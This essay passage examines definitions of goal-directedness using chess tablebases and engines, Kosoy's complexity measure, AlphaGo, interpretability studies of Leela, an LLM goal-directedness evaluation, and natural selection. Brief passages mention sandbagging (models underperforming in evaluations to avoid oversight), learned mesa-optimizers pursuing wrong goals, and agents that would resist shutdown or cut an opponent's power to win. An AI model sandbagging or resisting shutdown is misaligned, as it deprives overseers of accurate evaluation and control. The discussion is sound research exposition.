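A player who isn't in check but has no legal move is in *stalemate*, and the game is a draw. Suppose the rules change so that the stalemated player loses. White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black has a king on e8, and it is White's turn. Under the ordinary rules, this position is a draw. If the white king moves to e6, Black is in stalemate, and if it moves anywhere else, Black takes the pawn.

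The tablebase lists all of White's moves as draws, so it doesn't distinguish the move that now wins from the others and may select one that gives the pawn away. A search program needs only a small change to its code to find the win by looking one move ahead. It won't play perfectly under the new rule, because its method for evaluating distant positions was developed for the old one, but it will take any win its search finds. To apply the new rule to the tablebase, a programmer would have to rebuild it, and the seven-piece set took five months to build.

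The new rule is arguably a poor test because it changes what counts as winning, and a player who had been aiming at checkmate wouldn't be less goal-directed for ignoring it. Changing how the pieces move avoids this problem. If rooks can now move at most three squares, checkmate is still the aim, but the table will still output longer rook moves, which are no longer legal.

Predicting a system's behaviour from a goal is therefore different from showing that the system would adapt to reach that goal. Under the ordinary rules, the prediction "it will keep any win it has" is more reliable for a tablebase than for a grandmaster. After the rules change, it is no longer reliable for the tablebase, but it is still a good guide to the searching program. A definition based on prediction needs to specify which circumstances the predictions must cover. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for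 Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish whether it has mechanisms that store goals or only appears to have goals.

Such tests work on the tablebase because its only input is the position on the board. They wouldn't work on Block's robot, because its table has an entry for every history of sights and sounds. Some of those histories include someone announcing that stalemate now wins, so the robot would adapt as quickly as a person.

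Behavioural definitions can't distinguish the tablebase from a searching program that would always choose the same moves. MEG gives the two the same score, the method of Orseau and colleagues gives them the same odds of being an agent, and the intentional stance ascribes to both the same desire to win. *Discovering Agents* excludes the finished table because the table wouldn't adapt if its moves had different effects, but it might count the table and its builders together as an agent.

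A definition that requires internal search excludes a table that stores one move for each position, since such a table never compares alternatives. Real tablebases are a less clear case because they store results rather than moves. A program using Lichess's tables chooses a move by looking up the position each legal move leads to and comparing the results, which is a search one move deep. A programmer could run that comparison once for every position and store only the best moves. The new table would play exactly as before without comparing anything, and it is odd that it should lose its goal as a result. A defender could reply that neither table qualifies, because an earlier program did the search that produced the stored results. That seems right, but the definition then has to specify how much of the evaluation a system must do itself.

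### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy's measure also begins with behaviour, but it asks how long a program would have to be to do as well. In her definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are some utility function U and some prior ζ such that, for every policy π′:

if E_ζπ′[U] ≥ E_ζπ[U], then K(π′) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the policy being measured, and **π′** is any policy compared with it, including π itself.
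- **U** is the utility function that describes the supposed goal.
- **ζ** is a *prior*, a set of beliefs about how the world responds to what the system does.
- **E_ζπ[U]** is the expected utility of following π if those beliefs are used to work out the probabilities.
- **K** is description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something.
- **ζ₀** is the *Solomonoff prior*, which gives some weight to every world that a computer could simulate, and more weight to worlds with shorter programs.
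- **D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far ζ departs from ζ₀. It is zero when they are the same and infinite if ζ rules out something that ζ₀ considers possible.

This means that any program that serves the goal as well as π does must be at least g bits longer than a description of the goal and the beliefs. With Shah's utility function for the twitching robot, g is close to zero, because describing the function takes about as many bits as describing the twitches.

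Kosoy intended the divergence to prevent a similar trick with beliefs, in which someone justifies any behaviour by supposing that the world punishes everything else. The term may not prevent this as written, because a prior that puts half its weight on ζ₀ and half on a fantasy is at most one bit away from ζ₀, however elaborate the fantasy is. Her later version, in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* (2023), instead subtracts the length of a joint description of the goal and the beliefs.

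The original measure has a ceiling, which follows from letting π′ be π. A policy does exactly as well as itself, so the condition is met and K(π) ≥ D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g. Rearranging this gives:

g ≤ K(π) − K(U) − D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ)

The later version has the corresponding limit, since Kosoy notes that a policy's score can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant.

The formula does not take into account how a system produces its behaviour. K(π) is the length of the *shortest* program for the policy, so the 18.4 terabytes of the seven-piece tablebase hardly matter, because a much shorter program could generate the whole table and then read off the move. A table and a searcher that always give the same outputs have the same policy, and therefore the same score.

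The ceiling also limits any policy with a short program. Suppose a 20,000-bit program could play perfect chess, given unlimited time, by following every line of play to the end. Its score would be at most 20,000 bits, and probably far less, because much of the program would consist of the rules of chess, which a description of the goal also needs. Exhaustive search wins at least as often as any other player, so it is also one of the policies counted in that player's score. No player could therefore score higher than this for the goal of winning, apart from the effect of whatever weight ζ gives to worlds where nobody is playing chess.

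This looks like a false negative if a high score is supposed to mark a strongly goal-directed system. Kosoy could reply that she meant to measure intelligence as well as goal-directedness, and that a policy that fits in a few pages shouldn't count as very intelligent. In her unbounded version, only a policy that no computer could follow has an infinite score.

*Goals and short descriptions* seems to take the opposite view, because it associates goal-directedness with policies that are short compared with a typical lookup table. A table of 1,000 situations with four possible moves in each takes 2,000 bits to write out. There are fewer than 2¹⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 1,990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand such tables can be shortened by more than ten bits. A trained policy, by contrast, can be described by giving the training algorithm and the reward.

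Kosoy compares the policy with its goal, and *Goals and short descriptions* compares it with a random table. The two ideas are compatible, because a policy could be much longer than its goal and much shorter than a random table. Shortness alone can't be enough for goal-directedness, since a policy of always making the same move is shorter than almost any other.

### Charging for computation

Kosoy also proposed a version that replaces K with C, which is the program's length plus a penalty for the time and memory needed to prepare the policy and to run it. Preparation corresponds roughly to training a network or building a tablebase. The time penalty grows with the logarithm of the time, so searching through 2ⁿ possibilities adds about as much to C as writing n more bits into the program.

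The ceiling becomes C(π) − C(U) − D_KL(ζ₀‖ζ), with the Solomonoff prior also replaced by one based on C. A brute-force search can now score more than the length of its program, which partly repairs the second problem. How much more depends on the weight given to computation. If each doubling of the time adds one bit, visiting all 424 trillion positions in the seven-piece tablebase once adds only 49 bits, compared with 4,900 if each doubling adds 100 bits. Kosoy suggested fixing the weight of program length at one and left the other weights open.

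The first problem remains because C(π) measures the minimum resources needed to produce the policy, regardless of how the system actually produces it. A table and a searcher with the same outputs therefore still get the same score. Her 2023 measure went back to description length without counting computation, and she wrote there that it would eventually have to be modified to use a less extravagant prior and a matching measure of complexity.

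### AlphaGo without its search

Trained networks fall between a table and a search. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a search through possible continuations with a *policy network*, which takes a board position and gives each move a probability. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver and colleagues (2016) first trained this network to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself and rewarding it for winning.

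They also tested the improved network without any search. It won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that looked ahead by simulating 100,000 continuations before each move.

The network can't be a lookup table in Block's sense, because Go has far more positions than the network has weights, and the network plays well in positions no one has seen before. Its first stage of training resembles Jones copying grandmasters, although the network had to learn on its own which features of their moves to copy. The second stage weakens the comparison further, because it trained the network directly to win.

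The intentional stance treats the network as wanting to win, as would any behavioural definition that ignores how it chooses moves. A definition based on internal search excludes the network unless its layers carry out something like a search in a single pass, and someone would have to examine its internals to find out. If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the network on its own would keep playing for more territory. AlphaGo's search would score its simulated games by the new rule, so it would at least start to produce evidence against the network's moves.

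Kosoy's ceiling also applies to networks. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned only by playing against itself. If its random numbers came from a seed, anyone with enough computing power could recreate it from the training program and the seed. We therefore can't infer the length of its shortest description from its millions of weights, and under the version of the measure that doesn't penalize computation, its score can't exceed the combined length of the program and seed.

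AlphaGo's policy network is a *frozen* policy when it plays a match, since its weights no longer change after training. Kenton and colleagues class such policies with the installed thermostat, but a frozen policy isn't necessarily inflexible. If a network controlled the mouse on the icy floor, remembered previous trials and had trained on many arrangements of ice and cheese, it could respond to repeated slipping by choosing the other direction, without any change to its weights. Its policy would have changed if a policy is a rule for a single trial, but not if it is a rule for whole histories. *Discovering Agents* could therefore give either verdict, as it could for the thermostat's hours of heating.

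### What general competence requires

A tablebase needs to serve only one goal. In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents that can pursue many. Each agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of many steps, as part of its input. Its world has finitely many states, and the chances of moving from one state to another stay the same. They proved that if the agent comes reasonably close to the best possible success rate on all goals up to a certain length, its policy contains an approximate model of that world.

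The proof shows how to extract the model by giving the agent choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. She lets the agent choose between two goals, making the door open at most k times in 100 presses or making it open more than k times. The agent's first move shows which it has chosen. An agent that knows how the door behaves will choose the second goal when k is low and the first when k is high. If it switches at around k = 70, the door opens about 70 per cent of the time. Using four times as many presses roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the error.

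The result doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals they can reach in a single step, because they can succeed without knowing these probabilities. It also gives no reason to expect a model in a system with one fixed goal. The experimenter can't get answers from a chess table because it has no input for a new goal.

For more general systems, the theorem makes it harder to say that competence is only a collection of habits. But the theorem concerns the information in a policy, and the agent need not use that information to plan. If programmers extended Block's table to cover every goal as well as every history, the experimenter could question it about the door in the same way and recover the same probabilities, even though the machine would only be looking up each answer.

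## Chess engines: clear goals of narrow scope

Most people who propose a definition of goal-directedness want it to include chess engines. An engine has a goal that anyone can state, it works through the consequences of its moves before choosing one, and its code contains a measure of how well it is doing.

### Choosing a move

An engine treats the game as a tree of positions, in which each legal move leads to a new position. The engine can rarely follow every line to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and scores the positions there with an *evaluation function*. The crudest evaluation function counts material, giving 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

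Suppose material is level and the engine, playing White, considers three moves. Its queen can take a rook, but a pawn guards the rook. Its knight can take an unguarded pawn, or its king can step aside. Black can capture something only if the queen takes the rook. After one move by each side, White's lead in material is:

| White's move | If Black captures | If Black doesn't capture |
|---|---|---|
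| Queen takes rook | 5 − 9 = −4 | +5 |
| Knight takes pawn | No capture available | +1 |
| King steps aside | No capture available | 0 |

The engine assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so it scores the three moves at −4, +1 and 0, and takes the pawn. If it had looked only one move ahead, it would have taken the rook and lost its queen. The same rule, called *minimax*, works at any depth. The engine works backwards from the furthest positions, choosing the highest score on White's turns and the lowest on Black's.

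With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead means scoring about 900 positions, and looking six moves ahead means scoring about 729 million. Engines therefore skip sequences of moves that can't affect the choice, and the best ones evaluate positions with more than a count of pieces. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Stockfish 16 combines its search with a small, fast neural network that scores positions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) also uses a neural network to score positions, and to suggest which moves are worth exploring.

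A programmer can make the engine try to lose by putting a minus sign in front of White's evaluation while keeping the engine's assumption that Black tries to win. The engine then ranks −4 above 0 and +1, so it gives up its queen for the rook. If the programmer reverses the sign for both players, the engine assumes that Black is trying to lose too. It predicts that Black would refuse the queen and leave White five points ahead, so it moves its king instead. Both versions search the same tree as deeply as the original. The goal and the ability to pursue it are in different parts of the code, so a programmer can change one without changing the other.

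### Predicting the winner

Dennett's onlooker could predict that a chess program would take an undefended queen because that move was clearly best. In most positions several moves are reasonable, and she would have to play about as well as the program to know which it would choose. She can still predict that it will beat her, because many different games end in a win for the stronger side, and if she finds a good defence, the program will look for a move that answers it.

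This prediction depends on skill as well as on the goal. If Stockfish plays a copy of itself, both sides have the same goal, so knowing the goal doesn't help us predict who will win. Under the Elo system, which rates players by their results, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent of the available points. If we know only that a program is trying to win, we can confidently predict that it will win only when its opponent is much weaker. Against an equal opponent, we can still make more modest predictions, such as that the program won't give away its queen for nothing.

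Dennett also described a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description was useful for predicting how the program would play, even though the early queen moves came from the combined effect of its rules, none of which specified that aim. For Dennett, then, a program can have an aim that isn't written in its code.

### Internal search

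A stricter definition requires the system to represent its goal internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) calls a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system.

The chess engine meets this definition exactly. The possible plans are sequences of legal moves, the engine searches them by expanding the game tree, and the evaluation function is the explicit objective. Hubinger and colleagues list planning algorithms as examples of optimizers. They define an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, so a bottle cap doesn't qualify, no matter how reliably it keeps water in.

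The rival's program was also an optimizer, but getting its queen out early wasn't its objective. At most, that was part of its *behavioural objective*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for the goal an observer would infer from what a system does.

Taken literally, their definition makes the engine's goal a high evaluation, which is not quite the same as a win. An engine that counts only material and looks two moves ahead will take a pawn even if this allows checkmate several moves later. One could say that its goal was to win and it misjudged the position, or that its goal was to gain material and it succeeded. The choice between these descriptions matters little for a hand-written engine, because anyone can read the evaluation function and see how it differs from winning.

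Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with trained networks, whose objectives nobody can simply read. Training might produce a network that runs its own search, and they call such a network a *mesa-optimizer*. In one of their examples, an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it would go to the red objects as competently as it used to go to the doors. Like the engine with the minus sign, it would have kept its ability while pursuing the wrong goal, but no programmer would have chosen that goal.

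In a footnote, they say they expect search to produce coherent objectives, but it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. The chess engine is no help in answering this, because it has both search and a coherent objective.

### Nothing beyond the board

The engine counts as less goal-directed by Richard Ngo's six traits, which were his attempt to describe the kind of agency that might make an advanced AI system dangerous.

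Ngo uses *self-awareness* to mean understanding that one is part of the world and that one's behaviour affects it. A chess engine has almost none. A tournament engine takes account of the time left on its clock, but its search tree contains only board positions, so it leaves out events such as someone unplugging the computer.

*Planning* means considering a wide range of action sequences, including long ones, and *consequentialism* means choosing among them by the value of their outcomes. A chess engine does both more thoroughly than any person. Human players sometimes make a move out of habit or because they like that kind of move.

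*Scale* means sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future. Within a game, an engine can sacrifice its queen for a checkmate ten moves later. It doesn't consider anything after the game, so it would never lose on purpose to make next week's opponent overconfident.

*Coherence* means that the whole system works towards the plan it judges best. An engine scores well on coherence because all its parts serve the same evaluation. It may abandon a plan from one move to the next, but only when a new search finds a better one.

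*Flexibility* means adapting plans as circumstances change. An engine can respond to any legal move, but if an electronic board reports a bishop as a pawn, the engine will keep planning for the wrong position.

The engine therefore lacks self-awareness, has scale and flexibility only within the game, and scores highly on the other three traits. Ngo has said that a goal-directed agent should score highly on most of the six, so the engine is a borderline case. This is strange, since most people would say it clearly has a goal, but it makes sense for Ngo's purpose. Assuming that Stockfish wants to win predicts its moves well but the rest of its behavior badly. For example, nobody expects it to stop people from switching it off, though an engine that wants to win should have a reason to, like the robot that fetches coffee.

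The engine's narrow scope comes from its list of possible moves and its model of what they lead to, not from a modest goal. Its evaluation puts no limit on what it would do to win. If a programmer added "cut the power to the opponent's computer" to the list, and the model predicted that this would win the game, the same search would select it.

Ngo thinks a goal itself can also be narrow. Someone who wants a coffee could slightly raise the probability of getting one by ordering ten, but most people would never think of it, because they aren't trying to maximise that probability. Similarly, a chess player may badly want to win without ever considering drugging her opponent. She could do it, but she doesn't treat it as part of the game. An ordinary chess engine doesn't have that option, so its good behaviour off the board is no evidence of what a more capable system would do with the same goal.

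### Ability and the use made of it

An engine that looks two moves ahead can have the same evaluation function as one that looks twenty moves ahead. The second will win far more often, but it doesn't seem any more directed at winning than the first. Measures based on success tend to miss this. Under MEG, for example, a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores higher than one that reaches it 80 per cent of the time, even if the second mouse is doing its best.

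Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities towards a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

A goal-directedness of 1 means the system does as well as it can, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a player who moves at random would score 0 points in a hundred games against a certain opponent. A weak engine that scores 20 points, the most it can, has a goal-directedness of 1. A grandmaster who could score 80 but is distracted and scores 40 has a goal-directedness of 0.5.

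The hard part is finding out what a system could do. Everitt and colleagues tested language models on each part of a task separately and used the results to predict how well they could do the whole task. In one task, a model was given three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, with a typical error of about 10 per cent, so averaging more of them would give a better estimate.

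In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 towers by adding errors like these to the true heights and stacking the two blocks that seemed tallest. They used the average height of these towers to estimate how tall a tower the model could build if it measured as carefully as in the separate test.

Suppose the blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 centimetres high, so choosing at random gives an average of 16. If the simulated towers average 17.8 and the model's own towers average 17.2, its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or about 0.67.

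In another task, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal in height as possible. In a harder version, they also had to build the towers, while 20 per cent of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them. In the last task, they also had to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Three of its five readings were above 10 centimetres, although no block in the experiment was that tall.

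The scores did not simply track performance. No model built the two towers perfectly when interrupted, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored close to 1 on that task because they did about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers when told what to build, but it did no better than the others when it also had to plan them, so its score was lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a property of the models themselves. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it", but still performed well below its ability.

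A low score doesn't show why a model did less than it could. Companies often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, and a model that stops measuring may be pursuing those aims instead. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. They also left out reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own actions, so the scores may not apply to newer systems.

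The method also assumes that models try harder on the small tests than on the whole task. If a model holds back on both, the method underestimates its ability and overestimates its goal-directedness. A model might do this on purpose. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* refers to work on *sandbagging*, in which models underperform during evaluations, arguably to avoid modification or oversight. Similarly, a chess player who deliberately loses his first few games gets a rating below his true ability.

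### Strong chess without explicit search

For decades, strong computer chess depended on search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues showed that a network could play well without looking ahead explicitly. They had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from ten million games, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It can't have memorised its moves, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data.

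It is unclear whether this network counts as an optimizer, even though it is described as "searchless". The program uses the network to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. That is a search through about 30 options using an explicit objective, though it doesn't look ahead to the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network to predict Stockfish's preferred move directly, and that version doesn't compare moves outside the network. In a test with smaller networks, the version that scored moves solved 83 per cent of a set of puzzles and the version that predicted moves solved 66 per cent, so it seems odd to say that only the first had a goal.

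The network that scored moves also lacked some of the coherence Ngo describes. It sorted its predictions into 128 bands, and in a winning position several moves could fall into the top band. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but played a line that took five. Because it had no memory of its earlier moves, it might have switched to another winning line on the next turn and never finished the game. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by using Stockfish to choose among the top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win.

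Networks of this kind adapt only partly to new circumstances. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) took a network trained to copy chess moves and tested it on Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, and on Horde, which gives one side many pawns and no other pieces. The network followed the rules in unfamiliar positions but adapted its strategy less well than programs that search. Against people on Lichess, it played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess.

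The networks may also look ahead internally. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network from the Leela project that advances a pawn to trap a white rook, but does not try this if the white pawn that blocks the rook's retreat is missing. This behaviour could come from looking ahead or from recognising a pattern, and the moves alone don't show which.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside a Leela network that gives each legal move a probability without any outside search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

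To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered position and copied its activations for one square into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the square of White's second move reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower its probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Copying those for most other squares had a much smaller effect. They also trained a simple classifier to predict White's second move from the network's activations, and it was right 92 per cent of the time.

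A search in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues has to compare alternatives, so looking ahead along one line does not qualify. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence of comparison. When Cruz interfered with the squares involved in one promising line, the network often switched to another. He also found traces of moves up to seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns, although the traces of the furthest moves were faint and the results varied greatly with the type of position. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that a Leela network reasons about possibilities in parallel.

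The objective that such a search would use is harder to find. One output of Leela's network estimates the chance of winning, and another gives its move probabilities. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that the second learned to imitate how often a conventional search had examined each move in recorded games. Training therefore rewarded that output for matching a search and only indirectly for winning.

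The two outputs can disagree. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if its later layers were skipped. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move and the final output did not. Nearly half of these ended in checkmate, and most required a sacrifice, but the network usually chose a quiet move instead. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found were still present. In 97 per cent of cases, the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

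When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to weaken the network's preference for safe play, it solved 72 per cent of these puzzles. They also found that its training target would have put almost all the weight on the winning move, so the preference looks more like a habit than a goal of playing safely. The habit seems to work in most positions but override the right answer in these. By the standard of Everitt and colleagues, the network has an ability it doesn't fully use. A conventional engine plays whichever move its search scores highest, but finding look-ahead inside a network is not enough to show that the network acts on it.

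## Evolution and growing trees

Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ, their offspring tend to resemble them, and some kinds leave more offspring than others. Over many generations it has produced eyes, wings and immune systems, which look planned. But unlike a chess engine, natural selection does not look ahead. It also has no representation of a goal and no body apart from the organisms it acts on.

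Selection's lack of foresight affects which mutations can spread. Suppose one mutation cuts an animal's offspring from ten to nine, but a second mutation on top of it would raise the number to twelve. A chess engine would accept the first loss for the later gain. Selection works against the first mutation regardless of what the second would add, so the two would come together only by luck.

### Whether selection is an optimiser

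Yudkowsky treats natural selection as an optimisation process in his essays on evolution, and his measure of optimisation supports this. Very few arrangements of the matter in a hawk would produce something that can spot a mouse from the air, so the hawk's eye scores a large number of bits. His extra condition, that no description without optimisation works better, is harder to apply. "Variants that leave more offspring become more common" is a short mechanical description, but it predicts little about eyes until someone works out which variants would help, and biologists usually do that by asking what an eye is for.

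Hubinger and colleagues also call evolution an optimiser. But their definition requires a system to search internally through options and score them by an explicitly represented objective. One critic found that evolution doesn't seem to fit this definition.

The critic's weakest argument was that evolution isn't a separate system. A person who designs a bottle cap is separate from the cap, but nobody can identify a system called evolution that is separate from the organisms. The nearest candidate might be all the matter on the Earth's surface. A reader replied that some optimisation processes have a system in charge of them and others don't, and that nothing important seems to depend on which kind evolution is.

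The critic also argued that nothing in nature represents fitness, whereas a training program contains the formula for the error it reduces. The same reader answered with a line of code that replaces a guess, y, with y × (1.5 − xy²/2). Each repetition brings y closer to 1/√x. If x is 4 and the first guess is 0.4, the next three guesses are 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998, and the right answer is 0.5. The program is plainly optimising, even though it never calculates how far off the guess is.

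The critic accepted that this part of the definition needs changing. The reader guessed that Hubinger and colleagues included it to exclude things like rocks, which maximise some objective if an observer may invent one afterwards. A looser condition would also exclude them, by requiring that an observer can work out the objective fairly directly from how the process works, without running it. For natural selection, the obvious candidate for the objective is *fitness*, which in the simplest models is the number of offspring an individual leaves.

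### Two models of fitness

Two small models can test whether selection maximises fitness. In both, the population is very large and individuals produce exact copies of themselves. A type's share of the next generation is its current share times the number of offspring each member leaves, divided by the population's average number of offspring.

In the first model, slow breeders always leave one offspring and fast breeders always leave two. If 1 per cent of the population are fast breeders, the average number of offspring is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.01. The ratio of fast to slow breeders doubles every generation, and the average approaches 2.

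Average fitness can never fall in a model of this kind. Its change from one generation to the next equals the variance in fitness divided by the average, and variance, which measures how much individuals differ, can't be negative. Here the variance starts at 0.0099, so the average rises by 0.0099/1.01, or about 0.0098.

In the second model, individuals meet in random pairs and play a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves 5. If x is the share of cooperators:

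- a cooperator leaves 3x offspring on average
- a defector leaves 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x
- the population's average is 1 + 3x − x²

A defector always leaves 1 + x more offspring than a cooperator, where x is the fraction of cooperators in the population. When 99 per cent of the population cooperates, a cooperator leaves 2.97 offspring and a defector leaves 4.96, so defectors spread. As they do, they meet fewer cooperators to exploit.

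| Generation | Fast breeders | Average offspring, first model | Cooperators | Average offspring, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 24% | 1.24 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 10 | 91% | 1.91 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 98% | 1.98 | 3% | 1.09 |
| Long run | 100% | 2 | 0% | 1 |

Selection nearly doubled average fitness in the first population but cut it by two-thirds in the second, because in the second model an individual's fitness depends on what the others do. So selection doesn't maximise average fitness in general, although it does when fitnesses are constant.

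A defender could say that selection maximises something else that it always increases. In the second model, that would be the share of defectors. But the defender would be inferring this goal from the outcome, as with Shah's utility function for the rock.

In some populations even this is impossible. Male side-blotched lizards have orange, yellow or blue throats, and males of each colour find mates in a different way. When orange males are common, yellow males spread. Blue males then replace the yellow ones, and orange males replace the blue. A quantity that rose at every step would be higher at the end of this cycle than at the beginning, but the mix of colours is the same at both points, so no quantity that depends only on the mix can rise at every step. Similarly, if someone pays to swap drinks in a circle, no quantity that depends only on which drink they have can rise with every swap.

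The critic used the lizards as a third argument against calling evolution an optimiser, but lost confidence in it when the reader brought up AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its opponent kept changing, so the best way to play kept changing too, and its training could in principle have gone round in circles. It was still clearly optimisation, which is a good reason not to make steady progress part of the definition of an optimiser. The example gives less support to the claim that fitness is selection's goal, because AlphaZero's program contained a fixed test for winning, which a programmer could have changed. A population can't reach the condition "leave more offspring than the others", since there are always others.

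Another reader defended a more modest claim, that selection optimises locally, for a given population in a slowly changing environment. Horseshoe crabs and coelacanths, for example, have kept much the same form for a very long time. Fitnesses stay roughly constant when the environment changes slowly, so the first model supports the claim.

### Organisms as agents, selection as an agent

*Agents and Goals in Evolution* (Okasha, 2018) distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as an agent and treating natural selection itself as one, as people do when they speak of Mother Nature choosing the best traits. Wilson's (2019) review reports that Okasha finds the first practice well grounded and the second often confusing. Okasha also concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so biologists who expect organisms to be well adapted need evidence from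 the organisms. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, but notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019), the biologist Andy Gardner objects that Okasha missed the purpose of the agent concept. Gardner argues that biologists use it to derive predictions. To say that a trait has an optimum, they must say whose goal it serves, but they needn't believe that any real trait has reached its optimum. R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 relates the increase in fitness due to selection to the variation in fitness that organisms can inherit, and Gardner interprets it as showing that the individual organism is the agent and fitness is its goal. When relatives affect one another, the goal becomes *inclusive fitness*, which also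 includes effects on relatives' offspring.

The second model partly supports him. Anyone who treats each individual as trying to leave as many offspring as possible will predict defection, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Someone who treats the population as an agent trying to raise its average will wrongly predict cooperation.

Gardner allows that a group can count as an agent when its members don't compete, as in a group of clones. If individuals in the second model play only against copies of themselves, cooperators always leave 3 offspring and defectors always leave 1. The fitnesses are then constant again and average fitness rises to 3, so treating the group as the agent works in that population.

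These results show that thinking in terms of agents can give the right predictions, but not that Fisher's theorem can be used to identify the agent. In the models, the payoffs and the pairing determine whether to look at the individual or the group. Veit quotes Okasha's reply that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher.

### What selection, lineages and organisms each aim at

When people say that the goal of life is to reproduce, they might mean that the goal belongs to selection, to a lineage, or to each organism. *What does Maxwell's demon want from life* (van Hateren, 2014) argues that high fitness is only an "as if" goal of selection, which observers notice after the fact, but that a lineage can have a real goal if its members contain an estimate of their own fitness and change more when that estimate is low.

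A swimming bacterium works in a similar way. It changes direction at random, but more often when conditions are getting worse, so it drifts towards food without steering. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015) applies the same idea to both behaviour and heredity. The organism's goal is then a high *estimate* of its own fitness, and selection eliminates lineages whose estimates stray too far from their real fitness. It is an open question how many organisms contain such a unified estimate. Hunger, pain and cold each carry some information about an animal's prospects, and van Hateren leaves open how an organism keeps such sub-goals in line with the overall one.

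A lineage without any such estimate can still adapt in a way that an installed thermostat can't. When soot darkened tree trunks in industrial England, birds could easily see pale peppered moths, and dark ones became common. When the air got cleaner, pale ones became common again. The lineage changed its colour when the consequences of being pale changed, as the definition by Kenton and colleagues requires. No single moth changed colour, so by this test the lineage, at most, has a goal.

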